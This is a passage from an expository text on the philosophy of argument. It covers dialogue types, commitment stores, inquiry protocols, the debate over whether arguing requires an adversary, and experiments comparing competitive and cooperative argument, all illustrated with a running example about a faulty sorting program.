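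| Information-seeking | One party lacks information | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge | Spread knowledge |
| Eristic (quarrels and other verbal fights) | Antagonism | Hit out at the other and win in the eyes of onlookers | Reach a temporary accommodation |

A and B could have all six types of dialogue about the sorting program. If A claims that the program sorts every list and B disagrees, they are in a persuasion dialogue. If neither knows whether it does and both want to find out, they are in an inquiry. They might also negotiate over who pays for repairs, deliberate about when to release the program, or quarrel about who is to blame for its faults.

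In a persuasion dialogue, the parties' personal aims conflict because each wants the other to give way, but both want to settle the matter by argument. On this account, even a quarrel has a shared purpose, since it lets people vent feelings that might otherwise lead to a physical fight. Walton held in *Informal Logic* that anyone in a dialogue is obliged both to pursue their own goal and to cooperate.

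The number of dialogue types is partly a matter of choice. *Classification of Information-Seeking Dialogue* (Wen and Zhai, 2024) reports that Walton began with eight, reduced these to six, and later added a seventh, discovery, in which people look for a hypothesis worth testing.

### Commitment stores and retraction

Comparing persuasion with inquiry in detail requires a record of what each party has said. The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin introduced such a record, the commitment store, in his 1970 book *Fallacies*. Each party's store lists what that party has asserted or conceded. Hamblin wanted to study dialogues with rules, which he called dialectical systems. *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) traces this term through the book.

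A store records a speaker's commitments, which may differ from the speaker's beliefs. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, treats commitment as something that people can infer from what a speaker says and does. A may privately doubt the program and still be committed to the claim that it works. Computer models of dialogue also separate commitments from beliefs. Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* describes each agent as constructing its arguments from its private beliefs and from what is already on the public record.

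One of Hamblin's systems lets the parties take back commitments as often as they like. Krabbe (1999) argues in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* that this is a problem because B, who doubts A's claim, could grant a premise, wait for A to build an argument on it, withdraw it, and keep doing this forever. But a persuasion dialogue needs some retraction, because it succeeds only if A gives up the claim or B gives up the doubt. People also have to retract something when they contradict themselves. In one of Krabbe's examples, a speaker who claims never to answer questions admits to having just answered one, and retreats to "sometimes".

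Krabbe's solution is to have different rules for different kinds of commitment. An assertion is a statement that the speaker must defend if asked. The speaker may withdraw it without explaining why, but withdrawing one premise also removes the premises that worked together with it, and withdrawing the original thesis loses the dispute. A mere concession is a statement that the speaker lets the other side use but does not have to defend. Speakers can withdraw some concessions freely and others only with a good reason, but they cannot withdraw the agreed starting points without leaving the dialogue. If B denies that A's claim follows from what B has conceded, A may demand a strict game in Lorenzen's style to settle the point.

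Inquiry is stricter than persuasion. Walton calls it cumulative, since the parties try to establish each premise firmly enough that they will not have to retract it. They can do this because nobody has to take a side before the evidence has been collected.

### The sorting dispute as persuasion and as inquiry

Suppose that A's program first passes each list through a ready-made routine called Tidy, then swaps neighbouring numbers until none are out of order. A knows this, but does not know that Tidy deletes repeated numbers. B knows what Tidy does, but not that A's program uses it, so neither knows enough to find the fault alone.

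Here is the dispute as a persuasion dialogue, with the stores after each move:

| Move | A's store | B's store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A claims that the program sorts every list | Sorts every list | Empty |
| 2. B asks why | Sorts every list | Empty |
| 3. A says that it sorted fifty test lists, implying that this is enough | Sorts every list; passed fifty tests; fifty tests are enough | Empty |
| 4. B grants the results but asks why fifty tests are enough | Sorts every list; passed fifty tests; fifty tests are enough | Passed fifty tests |
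| 5. A drops that argument and says that the program swaps neighbours until none are out of order, implying that any such program sorts every list | Sorts every list; swaps neighbours; swapping is enough | Passed fifty tests |
| 6. B accepts the new argument | Sorts every list; swaps neighbours; swapping is enough | Passed fifty tests; swaps neighbours; swapping is enough; sorts every list |

At move 5, A gives up the idea that fifty tests are enough. Krabbe's rule also removes the test results from A's store because they belonged to the same argument, although nobody doubts them. The dialogue has resolved the disagreement, but A and B now agree on something false.

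As an inquiry, the conversation might go like this:

| Move | A's store | B's store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. B raises the question of whether the program sorts every list | Empty | Empty |
| 2. A reports that it sorted fifty test lists | Passed fifty tests | Empty |
| 3. B asks what it does to a list | Passed fifty tests | Empty |
| 4. A says that it runs Tidy and then swaps neighbours | Passed fifty tests; runs Tidy; swaps neighbours | Empty |
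| 5. B says that Tidy deletes repeated numbers | Passed fifty tests; runs Tidy; swaps neighbours | Tidy deletes repeats |
| 6. A concludes that the program fails on 2, 1, 2 | Passed fifty tests; runs Tidy; swaps neighbours; Tidy deletes repeats; fails on 2, 1, 2 | Tidy deletes repeats |
| 7. B agrees | Passed fifty tests; runs Tidy; swaps neighbours; Tidy deletes repeats; fails on 2, 1, 2 | Tidy deletes repeats; runs Tidy; fails on 2, 1, 2 |

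The stores differ from the first move, because the claim that the program sorts every list never enters them in the inquiry. But the result depends on whether A mentions Tidy when describing the program. In the persuasion dialogue, A is looking for a reason to believe the claim, and Tidy does not seem to provide one, so A leaves it out. In the inquiry, A is answering a question about what the program does, so A mentions Tidy, and B can supply the missing fact.

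The persuasion dialogue would also have exposed the fault if B had asked for a full description of the program or tried the list 2, 1, 2. The inquiry would not have exposed it if A had forgotten to mention Tidy. Finding the fault depends on B asking the right question in the persuasion dialogue, but more on A volunteering the right fact in the inquiry.

### A formal system for inquiry

In *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, Black and Hunter designed rules that guarantee two computer agents will bring out such facts. They had medicine in mind, where people often have to combine their different knowledge to make a decision.

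The agents can open a dialogue on a topic, assert an argument, or propose to close the dialogue, which ends when both propose closing it in succession. Asserting an argument permanently adds its premises to the agent's store. Each agent can build arguments from its own beliefs and the other's store. In one example, the first agent knows that a implies b, b implies c, and c implies d, while the second knows only that a and b are true. To build an argument for d, the first agent opens further dialogues about c and b. The second agent supplies its two facts, and at move 15 the first can assert a complete argument from a to d.

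Black and Hunter call this argument inquiry. In a second kind, warrant inquiry, the agents also find out whether an argument survives objections. They arrange the arguments in a tree, with each argument's counterarguments below it. Every belief has a rank, and an argument is as strong as its lowest-ranked premise. A counterargument must be at least as strong as the part it attacks. An argument stands if all its counterarguments are defeated.

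Suppose the argument about swapping is at the top of the tree, and the argument about Tidy, below it, defeats it. If A had stronger evidence that this version of Tidy keeps repeated numbers, that evidence would defeat the argument about Tidy, and the argument about swapping would stand again. The agents can therefore change their conclusion without retracting anything, because a store can contain both a statement and the evidence against it.

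Rules about which moves are allowed don't guarantee that agents will make the useful ones. Black and Hunter point out that under an earlier inquiry protocol, two agents could fail to find an argument even though their combined beliefs contained one. They added a strategy in which an agent asserts any relevant argument it can. If it can't, it opens a further dialogue if it knows a rule that might help, and it closes only when it can do neither. They proved that agents who follow this strategy always reach the same conclusion as a single reasoner with both sets of beliefs. Pooling the beliefs would give the same result, but it could violate privacy or take too much communication.

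The proof does not guarantee a true conclusion, since both agents may be wrong. It also assumes honest agents, because the strategy lets them assert only what they can derive from their own beliefs and the other agent's store. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, a 2025 paper on a related system, adds explanation to inquiry so people can understand how the agents reason.

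### The cooperation that persuasion requires

People trying to persuade each other also have to cooperate, if only to be understood. The British philosopher Paul Grice described this cooperation in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). Under his cooperative principle, speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He divided the principle into four groups of maxims: give as much information as necessary and no more, say only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear.

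Listeners rely on these maxims to work out what speakers leave unsaid. If A says "it sorted the lists I tried", B can infer that A has not shown that it sorts the others, since a cooperative speaker who had shown this would have mentioned it. But how much a speaker should say depends on the purpose of the dialogue. A clearly ought to mention Tidy in the inquiry, but this is less clear in the persuasion dialogue, where A's job is to defend a claim.

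Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst proposed a fuller set of obligations in their theory of argument, pragma-dialectics. Their ideal is the critical discussion, in which the parties identify their disagreement, agree on roles and starting points, exchange arguments and criticism, and decide the outcome together. It has ten rules:

1. Let the other party put forward claims and doubts.
2. Defend your claim if asked.
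3. Attack only what the other party has actually claimed.
4. Defend your claim with arguments that bear on it.
5. Accept responsibility for premises you left unstated, and don't invent any for the other party.
6. Don't deny agreed starting points or pretend that others have been agreed.
7. Use suitable forms of argument and apply them correctly.
8. Use reasoning that is valid, or that becomes valid once the unstated premises are added.
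9. Give up your claim if your defence fails, and your doubt if the other party's defence succeeds.
10. Speak clearly and interpret the other party carefully.

These rules exclude threats, evasions and misrepresentation, but they don't require A to volunteer a fact that might help B's case. Krabbe observed in a 2009 chapter of Ribeiro's *Rhetoric and Argumentation in the Beginning of the XXIst Century* that the model requires only as much cooperation as the parties need to resolve their difference on the merits. It also leaves room for competition. Pragma-dialecticians avoid speaking of winning, but they speak of resolving a difference in one party's favour, which Krabbe thinks is much the same thing. A later version of the theory lets the parties manoeuvre for a favourable result within the rules.

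Krabbe found a similar mixture in Aristotle, who advised questioners to hide where their questions were leading, for example by asking for premises out of order or by occasionally objecting to their own argument. Yet Aristotle also told answerers to grant any premise more acceptable than the questioner's conclusion, even though this helped the questioner refute them. He called the discussion a common task and said that anyone who obstructed it was a bad partner.

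Krabbe argues for keeping some competition in the ideal model of dialogue. People in a dispute are often prejudiced, make mistakes and want to win, and they would get no useful advice from a model that ignored this. Wanting to win might lead them to better arguments, as long as the common task comes first. Krabbe describes three ways to combine competition and cooperation: require different amounts of cooperation in different types of dialogue, allow competitive tactics within a mostly cooperative dialogue, or put a competitive dialogue inside a cooperative one. *Co-Operational And Conflictual Models Of Discussion* (2002) also argues that conflict is not the opposite of cooperation, partly because disagreement leads people to look for mistakes in their own reasoning and in other people's.

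### Habermas on understanding and success

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that language primarily serves mutual understanding. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he contrasts communicative action, in which speakers try to reach an understanding, with strategic action, in which they try to get a result by influencing others. A speaker who aims at understanding claims that what they say is true, that it is appropriate for them to say it, and that they mean it. The listener can question each of these claims and ask for reasons.

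A speaker can try to convince somebody without acting strategically in this sense. If A persuades B to release the program by explaining how it works, B is free to judge the explanation. If A threatens to dismiss B or hides a failed test, A is trying to get B's agreement whether or not there are good reasons for it. In Habermas's ideal discussion, anyone with something to contribute can take part, and the only coercion is that of the better argument. He regarded such a discussion as a cooperative search for truth, even between people who disagree.

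Habermas also claimed that strategic speech is parasitic on speech aimed at understanding. Lies support this claim best. A can deceive B about the tests only if B takes A to be reporting them honestly, so lying would not work if people did not usually expect honesty. The argument is weaker for open threats and hard bargaining, because B can understand a threat and give in to it without thinking that A has given a good reason. Strategic speakers need listeners to understand their words, but that is different from reaching agreement with them. Habermas's argument therefore gives good reason to think that deception depends on trust, but not that every dialogue aims at agreement.

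### Changes of type and false pretences

Suppose that A suspected Tidy of causing trouble but kept quiet about it in the persuasion dialogue. Habermas would call this concealed strategic action, whereas an A who simply thought Tidy irrelevant would be arguing in good faith. The moves and both commitment stores would be the same in either case, so a reader could not tell from the transcript which A was talking to B.

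Walton and Krabbe's types therefore describe what people ought to be doing better than they identify what people are doing. Real conversations also change type. In Walton and Macagno's example, a homeowner is negotiating with a builder, who suggests foundations two feet deep and says it is the owner's turn to give way. The owner proposes looking up the safety standards instead. The conversation becomes a search for information, which helps the negotiation continue. It could also have become a quarrel, which would have made a deal harder to reach.

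Some changes are tricks. In another of their examples, a wife offers to cook if her husband washes the dishes, and he replies, "Why should I?" She is proposing a deal, but he answers as if she had claimed that washing the dishes was his duty. Politicians do something similar when they use a question to attack someone. Walton cites a 1989 Canadian parliamentary debate in which opposition leader John Turner asked why the finance minister did not apply a new sales tax to his party's election lies.

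A shift from one type of dialogue to another may also be incomplete. Wen and Zhai describe a seller who wants 50 dollars for a handmade item and a buyer who offers 40. The buyer asks for the market price, and the seller replies that the market price does not measure the value of handicrafts. Walton had described information-seeking as highly collaborative, but this seller has a reason to withhold the information. Wen and Zhai conclude that when people ask and answer questions within a larger adversarial dialogue, they remain adversaries.

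Some dialogues have mixed goals from the start. Walton says that the parties to a debate mainly want to persuade a third party, such as an audience or a referee, and may not care whether they persuade each other. In AI debate, the third party is the judge.

### When truth-seekers let each other down

Even honest people who share a goal can fail to cooperate. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) models two debaters who want to know the truth but dislike changing their minds. Neither gains anything from defeating or converting the other.

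With three statements in dispute, there are eight possible positions, one for each way of calling the statements true or false. One position is correct, and each debater starts with a random one. Arguments eliminate positions. For example, "p, therefore q" eliminates every position on which p is true and q is false. A debater whose position has gone moves to a remaining one that requires as few changes of mind as possible. The debater's final payoff is

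u = w × v − d,

where v is the number of true beliefs at the end, d is the number of changes of mind along the way, and w is how many changes a true belief is worth. If w is 2.5, a debater who ends with two true beliefs after one change gets 4, while one who ends with three after four changes gets only 3.5. The first debater is better off, despite still being wrong about something.

The debaters' strategies differ in whose beliefs they use as premises and conclusions. Handfield and colleagues call a strategy bold if it refutes a debater's current position, whether the other debater's or the arguer's own. A conservative strategy keeps at least one debater's position safe from refutation, for example by drawing only conclusions the arguer already believes. Compromising strategies combine both debaters' beliefs and can change somebody's mind. "Refusenik" strategies, the simplest of which is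 to leave the debate, never change anyone's mind.

Handfield and colleagues compared several values of w for debates of one typical length. When w is 2.5, the debaters face a prisoner's dilemma in which both would do better if both compromised, but each has an incentive to be conservative. At 4.5, one debater does the bold work while the other compromises and benefits from it. At 9.5 there is no such dilemma, and in one equilibrium both debaters look for arguments against their own positions. But at all these values, it is also an equilibrium for both to refuse to debate.

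Caring more about the truth can make debaters' beliefs less accurate. For some parameter values, the model has no equilibrium in fixed strategies, so the debaters have to randomise, as in the game of repairing and testing described earlier. Each must choose odds that leave the other with no reason to prefer one strategy. When both value truth more, those odds can make the helpful strategies less common. Leaving the debate also becomes more attractive if debaters sometimes accept invalid arguments, because a long exchange can then eliminate the correct position.

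Debaters in this simple model cannot collect evidence, so neither could run the program on 2, 1, 2. Nobody in the model wants to win, so it also cannot show whether rivals would do better or worse than partners. It does show that people who share a goal may still disagree about who should take on the burden of reaching it. In the inquiry about the sorting program, A took on that burden by concluding that A's own program was faulty.

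## Whether arguing requires an adversary

The two debaters in Handfield and colleagues' model hold different beliefs, but neither gains from defeating the other. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether such people are adversaries, and about whether anyone can argue without being one.

### Objections to the contest model

Janice Moulton began the dispute in 1983 with a paper on what she called the adversary method, in which philosophers judge a position by exposing it to the strongest opposition they can find, often counterexamples. Moulton thought this method confined philosophers to questions with clearly defined opponents and drove them towards extreme positions. She also thought it led them to attack single elements of an opponent's case and neglect any wider inquiry. In the sorting dispute, an opponent who only has to refute A can stop after presenting the list 2, 1,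 2, without asking how Tidy affects every other program that uses it.

Stevens and Cohen point out that Moulton was objecting to a combination of the wish to win, the opposed roles and a preference for deductive reasoning. Govier recalls that Moulton and Maryann Ayim, who wrote on the same subject in 1988, also suspected that the harsh style of professional philosophers was limiting women's participation.

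In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), George Lakoff and Mark Johnson observed that English speakers talk about argument as if it were war, with positions to attack, claims to defend, and winners and losers. Lakoff and Johnson thought that this metaphor affects how people argue as well as how they describe arguing, and they asked readers to imagine a culture that treats argument as a dance. Daniel Cohen's 1995 paper "Argument is war and war is hell" suggested replacements for the war metaphor, such as diplomatic negotiation and barn-raising. A different metaphor might make people more polite when they argue, but it would not change their incentives.

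Cohen also asked what the loser of an argument loses. If B convinces A that the program is faulty, A has learned something, while B's belief hasn't changed. A may also avoid selling a broken program, so it seems strange to call A the loser. Aikin (2020), in *Argumentative Adversariality, Contrastive Reasons, and the Winners-and-Losers Problem*, regards this as the main objection to the contest model, though he thinks he can answer it. Judging the outcome of the dispute separately from what each side learns resolves part of the puzzle, since A can lose the dispute and still gain knowledge.

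But the loser gains knowledge only if the winner is right. In the persuasion dialogue in the previous section, B lost the argument and came away worse informed, having given up a justified doubt because A had left Tidy out of the description. Andrew Aberdein considers the view that philosophical arguments have no losers because they never end, and rejects it as plainly false. He agrees, though, that losers contribute something to philosophy.

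Sharon Bailin and Mark Battersby think the purpose of argument is to improve people's beliefs, and that the desire to win often gets in the way. If A wants to win, A has a reason not to mention Tidy. Bailin and Battersby would rather teach students to argue as people do in an inquiry, where everyone helps to find reasons, raise objections and revise the conclusion.

Phyllis Rooney and Catherine Hundleby add a moral objection to combative argument. A woman has to be assertive to do well in a combative setting, but other people may expect her to be deferential because she is a woman, and penalise her for being assertive. Govier had recommended politeness as a remedy, but Hundleby replied that the rules of politeness are stricter for women, so a strong objection that sounds normal from a man can sound rude from a woman. Govier now accepts this criticism. She also accepts Tempest Henning's point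 that directness, which Govier had treated as a mark of respect, is not one in every culture.

### Govier's six steps

Govier had been looking for whatever opposition would remain if everybody behaved well. Let X be the conclusion that somebody argues for. Her 1999 derivation runs like this:

1. I hold X.
2. So I think that X is correct.
3. So I think that not-X is incorrect.
4. So I think that people who hold not-X are mistaken.
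5. If I need to argue for X, I will therefore be arguing against not-X.
6. People who hold not-X are therefore my opponents, as far as X and my argument for it are concerned.

She herself put question marks beside steps 5 and 6. Rooney objects to steps 4, 5 and 6. Hundleby objects to the first three, because a person need not believe everything that follows from their commitments.

Step 5 is correct about evidence. Evidence that raises the probability of X lowers the probability of not-X by the same amount, because the two add up to one. If fifty passed tests raise the probability that the program works from 0.6 to 0.8, they lower the probability that it doesn't from 0.4 to 0.2.

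The step does not extend to every rival of X. Suppose B knows that exactly one of Tidy, the swapping routine and the printing code is at fault, and has no reason to suspect one more than another. Each then has a one-third probability of being at fault. If B shows that the printing code is sound, the probability for each of the other two rises to one half. This is equally good evidence for blaming Tidy and for blaming the swapping routine. Hundleby made a related point about claims that cannot both be true but could both be false. If A blames Tidy and B blames the printing code, refuting B does not show that A is right, so A still has to give reasons for blaming Tidy.

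Step 5 is also doubtful as a description of what people do when they argue. Someone may write out the case for X just to see how good it is, and may not even hold X, though step 1 requires it. Govier's example is a letter to a newspaper, whose writer doesn't know which readers disagree and will never hear from most of them.

Step 6 is trivially true if "opponent" means only a person who holds the contrary view. If it means a person whose success would be the arguer's failure, the step needs a further premise about what the two people want. For example, B may think that A's program is faulty and still hope, as its co-owner, that A will find the fault. Rooney objected that describing arguers as opponents misrepresents what a good argument does, which is to help people acquire and share truths. Govier herself had noted in 1999 that a critic who helps an arguer improve a case is more like an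 aide than an opponent.

She now calls the derivation flawed and says she could have questioned earlier steps as well. Step 4, for instance, follows from step 3 if "mistaken" means "has a false belief", but not if it means "has reasoned badly". Someone who has seen only the fifty successful tests could reasonably believe the program works.

Govier keeps the distinction between opposing a claim and opposing a person. B can deny that the program works without being against A. She still holds that argument is adversarial in a minimal sense, because anyone who tries to support a conclusion has to answer objections to it and reject the claims that it excludes. This opposition is between claims, so it could arise when one person is thinking alone. In a 2020 paper she described how a difference between two views can escalate into competition, then polarisation, and then demonising the people who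 hold them. She placed the shift from opposing claims to opposing persons at the stage of competition.

### Whether the critics refute themselves

Aikin argues that the critics of adversarial argument cannot state their case without arguing adversarially. His argument relies on contrastivism, the theory that a reason always favours one option over some particular alternative. Kiš, in *Arguments for Non-adversariality are not Self-refuting* (2025), illustrates the theory with someone who wants to get to a lecture on time. This is a reason to cycle rather than walk, but not a reason to cycle rather than drive. He reconstructs Aikin's argument roughly as follows:

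1. Reasons are contrastive.
2. If they are, then giving reasons is adversarial, because a reason for one option is a reason against another.
3. The critics give reasons for their view.
4. So the critics are adversarial, which is what they say arguers need not be.

Aikin found it odd that people reject adversarial argument and then argue against named adversaries, but he did not think this settled the question. He added that some of them had been quite aggressive towards him. Such inconsistency doesn't show that their view is wrong. As Kiš says, a smoker who warns others about smoking may be inconsistent but is still right about the risks.

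Kiš answers the rest by saying that the argument works only if the dispute over adversariality is a zero-sum game, in which one side's theory wins and the other's loses. He concedes that it refutes critics who want to show that cooperative argument is simply better. But some writers want to combine adversarial and cooperative argument. Katharina Stevens, for example, argued in 2016 that a good arguer needs both adversarial and cooperative virtues, and the practical wisdom to know which to use. It is better to cooperate when people misunderstand each other, because attacks then miss their target and cause frustration. Once they understand each other well and a decision is due, it may be time to look for weaknesses.

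Aikin's premises still apply to this reply. Kiš grants that Stevens's view adds a third option to the original two. But if reasons are contrastive, a reason for the third option is also a reason against the other two, so by step 2 Stevens is adversarial too.

Kiš also concedes too much, because "zero-sum" describes players' payoffs and theories have no payoffs. "The program works" and "the program is faulty" cannot both be true, whether A and B are competing for a prize or are joint owners who will gain equally from the right answer. Step 2 is therefore true if "adversarial" refers to claims, but unsupported if it refers to people. Bailin and Battersby accept that ideas must be set against one another. They deny that arguers must be opponents who want to win, and they can argue for this without becoming such opponents.

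Aikin defends the contest model better in his earlier work on metaphors. People can wage war justly or unjustly, he says, and the vocabulary of war helps describe what has gone wrong when an arguer behaves badly. Competitive sport depends on rules that both sides have accepted. Argument is a form of pacifism, since people who argue are settling their differences with words instead of weapons. These points don't show that arguing requires an opponent, but they give a reason not to treat every contest as an abuse.

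### Casey on changing people's beliefs

John Casey, in *Adversariality and Argumentation* (2020), calls an interaction adversarial when one party tries to impede or compel the other. People cannot choose their beliefs directly, so if B shows A that the program loses repeated numbers, A will believe it whether A wants to or not. Beliefs can also be unpleasant to hold, and they lead people to act. A may now have to delay the sale. Casey concludes that argument about beliefs is always adversarial, even between people who agree.

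Bernache Maldonado (2025), in *Argumentation, Cooperation, and Disagreement*, replies that people resist a new belief because they disagree with it, not because it is involuntary. They accept most of what a reliable person tells them without resistance. If B reports that the program has passed another test, A cannot help believing it and is pleased. B has still compelled A on Casey's definition, but if even welcome news counts as adversarial, then calling an exchange adversarial is little evidence of conflict.

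Casey is right that every way of arguing can change beliefs without the listener's permission. Stevens and Cohen agree, and they think arguing would be worthless otherwise. But people may consent to an argument and welcome its effects, so this power is not coercion. It still carries some responsibility, because an uninvited argument may be objectionable even if it is sound, for example when it takes away someone's chance to work out a question alone.

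### Choosing to be an opponent

Stevens and Cohen think much of the dispute comes from two ambiguous words. "Adversarial" may refer to the wish to win, the role of proponent or opponent, the job of raising objections, or the effect on beliefs that interested Casey. "Essential" may mean that something is part of what arguing is, that it is nearly always present, or that people cannot argue well without it. The table gives their answers.

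| What is adversarial | Part of what arguing is? | Nearly always present? | Needed to argue well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wish to win | No | Probably | No |
| The opposed roles | No | Yes | Possibly, for human beings |
| Raising objections | Undecided | Yes | Yes, for human beings |
| The effect on beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for human beings rest on people's tendency to notice evidence for their own views more readily than evidence against them. Arguers without this bias could raise all the necessary objections to their own conclusions, but real arguers do better if they know somebody else is looking for flaws. Stevens and Cohen would like that person to be an "angelic devil's advocate", who wants the arguer to succeed. They doubt that many people can play the part, because people tend to get carried away if they care about the argument and won't try hard enough if they don't.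 A half-hearted devil's advocate may even do harm, because the arguer will think the case has passed a serious test.

In 2018 Stevens and Cohen had defended adversarial roles against Bailin and Battersby, who think it is incidental who performs which task in an argument. In one of their examples, a couple argues about whose turn it is to walk the dog on a cold, wet night. One partner remembers that the other chased a raccoon away from the garbage the night before. If the two were inquiring into the fair division of chores, the partner who remembers ought to mention this. But it is not obvious that keeping quiet makes that partner a bad arguer.

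They think that a good arguer should usually prefer the least adversarial role that suits the situation, but that three things can justify a more adversarial one. First, arguers are biased. Second, they may have duties to other people, like a defence lawyer, who would betray the client by giving the prosecution arguments. Third, the other party may not cooperate. If B argues only for releasing the program while A presents both sides fairly, most of the arguments anyone hears will favour release, and A can restore the balance by arguing against it.

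Daoust examines the same problem with methods from economics in *Adversariality and Ideal Argumentation*. Even if perfect arguers would cooperate completely, imperfect ones should not necessarily cooperate as fully as they can. According to Kiš, Daoust calculates that people who want only to improve their beliefs do better with some adversariality than with none. That result depends on his assumptions and does not establish how much adversariality real people need.

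The disagreement with Bailin and Battersby has since narrowed. The 2018 paper defined an adversarial stance as arguing in order to win, which made it hard to defend opposed roles without also defending the wish to win. The 2020 paper separates the roles from the wish. In it, Stevens and Cohen also admit that they had made Bailin and Battersby seem more extreme than they are, since Bailin and Battersby use devil's advocates in their own teaching exercises.

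### Adversaries by interest

Dutilh Novaes, who proposed the dialogues between Prover and Skeptic, counts two people as adversaries if they have interests that cannot both be satisfied, or that conflict so that the more one is satisfied the less the other is, and if both pursue those interests. She allows that people might also be adversaries in other ways. By this standard, A and B are adversaries if only one of them can win the prize and both are trying to, but disagreeing about the program is not enough to make them adversaries.

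She also distinguishes three kinds of cooperation, each of which could occur in the sorting dispute:

- In egoistic cooperation, each party pursues their own interest, and the interests are compatible. A wants to be paid for a working program, and B wants to use one.
- In joint cooperation, the parties have a common interest that they can best achieve together. A and B own the program and want to find its faults before they sell it.
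- In altruistic cooperation, the interests conflict, but one party gives way. B could claim a bounty by reporting the fault, but tells A about it privately so that A can repair it first.

Dutilh Novaes thinks an argument should be adversarial in proportion to the existing conflict of interests. Scientists who examine a colleague's theory share an interest in getting it right, so they should criticise it thoroughly but constructively. They also compete for jobs and funding, and institutions should keep this rivalry from taking over the discussion. Where interests deeply conflict, as they often do in politics, people may have good reason to argue forcefully. Asking them to be cooperative may only hide the conflict and favour whoever is in charge. For example, a manager who insists on a constructive tone can make it hard for an employee to say that a product is dangerous. She suggests, as a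 rule of thumb, that the more powerful party should be less adversarial, while the less powerful may be more forceful.

Her rule covers how parties should argue once their interests conflict, so it can't be used to judge whether creating the conflict was a good idea. This limits how far it applies to a court, a bounty or a training method for AI debaters, each of which creates a conflict of interests on purpose.

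Bernache Maldonado thinks Dutilh Novaes overstates the role of conflict in human life. He holds that people argue mainly to coordinate what they do together, which requires that they need or want to cooperate and are free to disagree. He imagines a family that cleans the house every Sunday morning and a daughter who would rather go out with her friends. She can only obey or rebel if her parents tolerate no dissent, but if they allow it, she can give them reasons and offer to do her share later.

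Bernache Maldonado denies that disagreement makes people adversaries. Two chess opponents cooperate by keeping to the rules, but neither helps the other win. Two partners on the same team may disagree about the next move, though both want the best one. He thinks that people who argue are normally like the partners, because nobody can be both an ally and an adversary about the same thing.

The chess example is convincing, but the general claim is too strong. If A and B both want to divide a job but each wants the easier half, they are allies and adversaries over the same division of work. Similarly, the daughter and her parents all want to stay on good terms, but they want her to do different things on Sunday morning. His account of why people argue is, as he acknowledges, a historical hypothesis, and he does not try to prove it. It fits families and committees better than courtrooms, where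 the parties may have nothing left to do together.

### Which disagreements remain

Several of these disputes largely disappear once we distinguish the manner of arguing, the roles people take, the rewards they receive and the opposition between their claims. Nobody in the debate defends a sneering manner. Govier and Rooney can agree that A's claim excludes B's, and that this alone does not make A and B adversaries. Aikin can still hold that reasons are contrastive, and Bailin and Battersby can still treat argument as inquiry. Casey can say that arguments change minds involuntarily, and his critics can reply that this happens between friends too.

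Scholars still disagree about whether someone should be assigned to oppose. Bailin and Battersby want everyone to share the task of raising objections. This avoids tying anyone to a side, but it may also leave nobody responsible for finding the objection that defeats the argument. Stevens and Cohen would assign an opponent when bias or distrust is strong. These arrangements differ in the roles they give people, and people could share rewards under either one.

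Another open question is whether an opponent should have something to gain from winning. A prize might make B search harder for a list that breaks the program, but it might also lead B to exaggerate a trivial fault or hide evidence that A's program works. Definitions of argument cannot settle which effect is larger.

Rooney thinks that minimal opposition easily turns hostile. Govier replies that the two kinds of opposition remain distinct even if people slip from one to the other. She is right about the distinction, but somebody deciding how to run a seminar or a trial also needs to know how often people slip and why.

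Removing the prize for winning would not settle the moral dispute either. If listeners hear the same objection as firm from one speaker and rude from another, a rule that everyone must be polite treats those speakers unequally. Listeners can be unfair in this way even when everyone wants the same result.

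## What experiments with people show about arguing to win

Experiments can test whether a prize for winning makes B a better critic or a less honest one. Psychologists, education researchers and economists have run many experiments on competitive and cooperative argument, but they have measured three different outcomes: how much the arguers learn, how often a group reaches the right answer, and how often a third person who hears the argument reaches it. Any of these can improve without the others. For example, A could become a skilled advocate by defending the sorting program against B, and still persuade B and every onlooker of something false.

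### Arguing to win and arguing to learn

In *The influence of social interaction on intuitions of objectivity and subjectivity*, Fisher, Knobe and colleagues tested whether the goal of an argument changes how people think about truth. They recruited 130 people online and paired those who disagreed about subjects such as abortion, same-sex marriage and the teaching of evolution. Each pair had three four-minute text chats. The researchers told some pairs that the exchange was highly competitive and that their task was to outperform the other person, and told other pairs that it was highly cooperative and that their task was to learn as much as they could.

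After each chat, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that, since people hold opposite views on the issue, at least one side must be wrong. The average was 4.24 in the competitive condition and 3.39 in the cooperative one, a difference of 0.50 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary, and researchers use it to compare effects across experiments.

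Another 100 people gave the rating without chatting to anybody and averaged 4.44, about the same as the competitive group. Cooperation therefore seems to have made people less inclined to believe in a single right answer, while competition seems to have had little effect. The effect of cooperation was smaller (0.30) among 213 people who only wrote essays for an exchange that never took place. It also appeared when the researchers reworded the question (0.32) and when they promised anonymity (0.38). In the essay experiment, people told to compete were no more confident in their own positions than people told to cooperate.

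These ratings don't measure whether the participants' opinions were correct. Nobody checked, and for most of the topics nobody could have. Doubting that there is one right answer may be sensible about abortion but would be a mistake about the sorting program, which either sorts every list or doesn't. Cooperative partners may too readily treat factual disputes as matters of opinion, but Fisher and colleagues used only controversial topics, so their results don't show this.

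The experiments also varied the arguers' goals rather than their rewards. Participants in the chats earned a small bonus for each argument they completed, regardless of who argued better. The cooperative instructions changed the task too, asking people to learn from the other person instead of justifying a position. Fisher and colleagues mention earlier, unpublished work by two of them in which people who argued to win produced better arguments and looked for more knowledgeable people to argue with.

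### What the arguers learn

Education researchers have compared whole formats of argument. The best known is constructive controversy, which the brothers David and Roger Johnson developed at the University of Minnesota. Johnson, Johnson and Smith (2000), in *Constructive Controversy*, describe how a teacher might use it to discuss whether civil disobedience helps or harms a democracy. The teacher divides four students into two pairs and takes them through five steps:

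1. Each pair prepares the best case for the side the teacher has assigned to it.
2. Each pair presents its case as persuasively as it can.
3. The pairs attack each other's arguments and defend their own.
4. The pairs swap sides, and each presents the best case for the position it has been attacking.
5. All four drop their sides and write a joint report on a conclusion they can agree on. Each student then takes a test on both positions.

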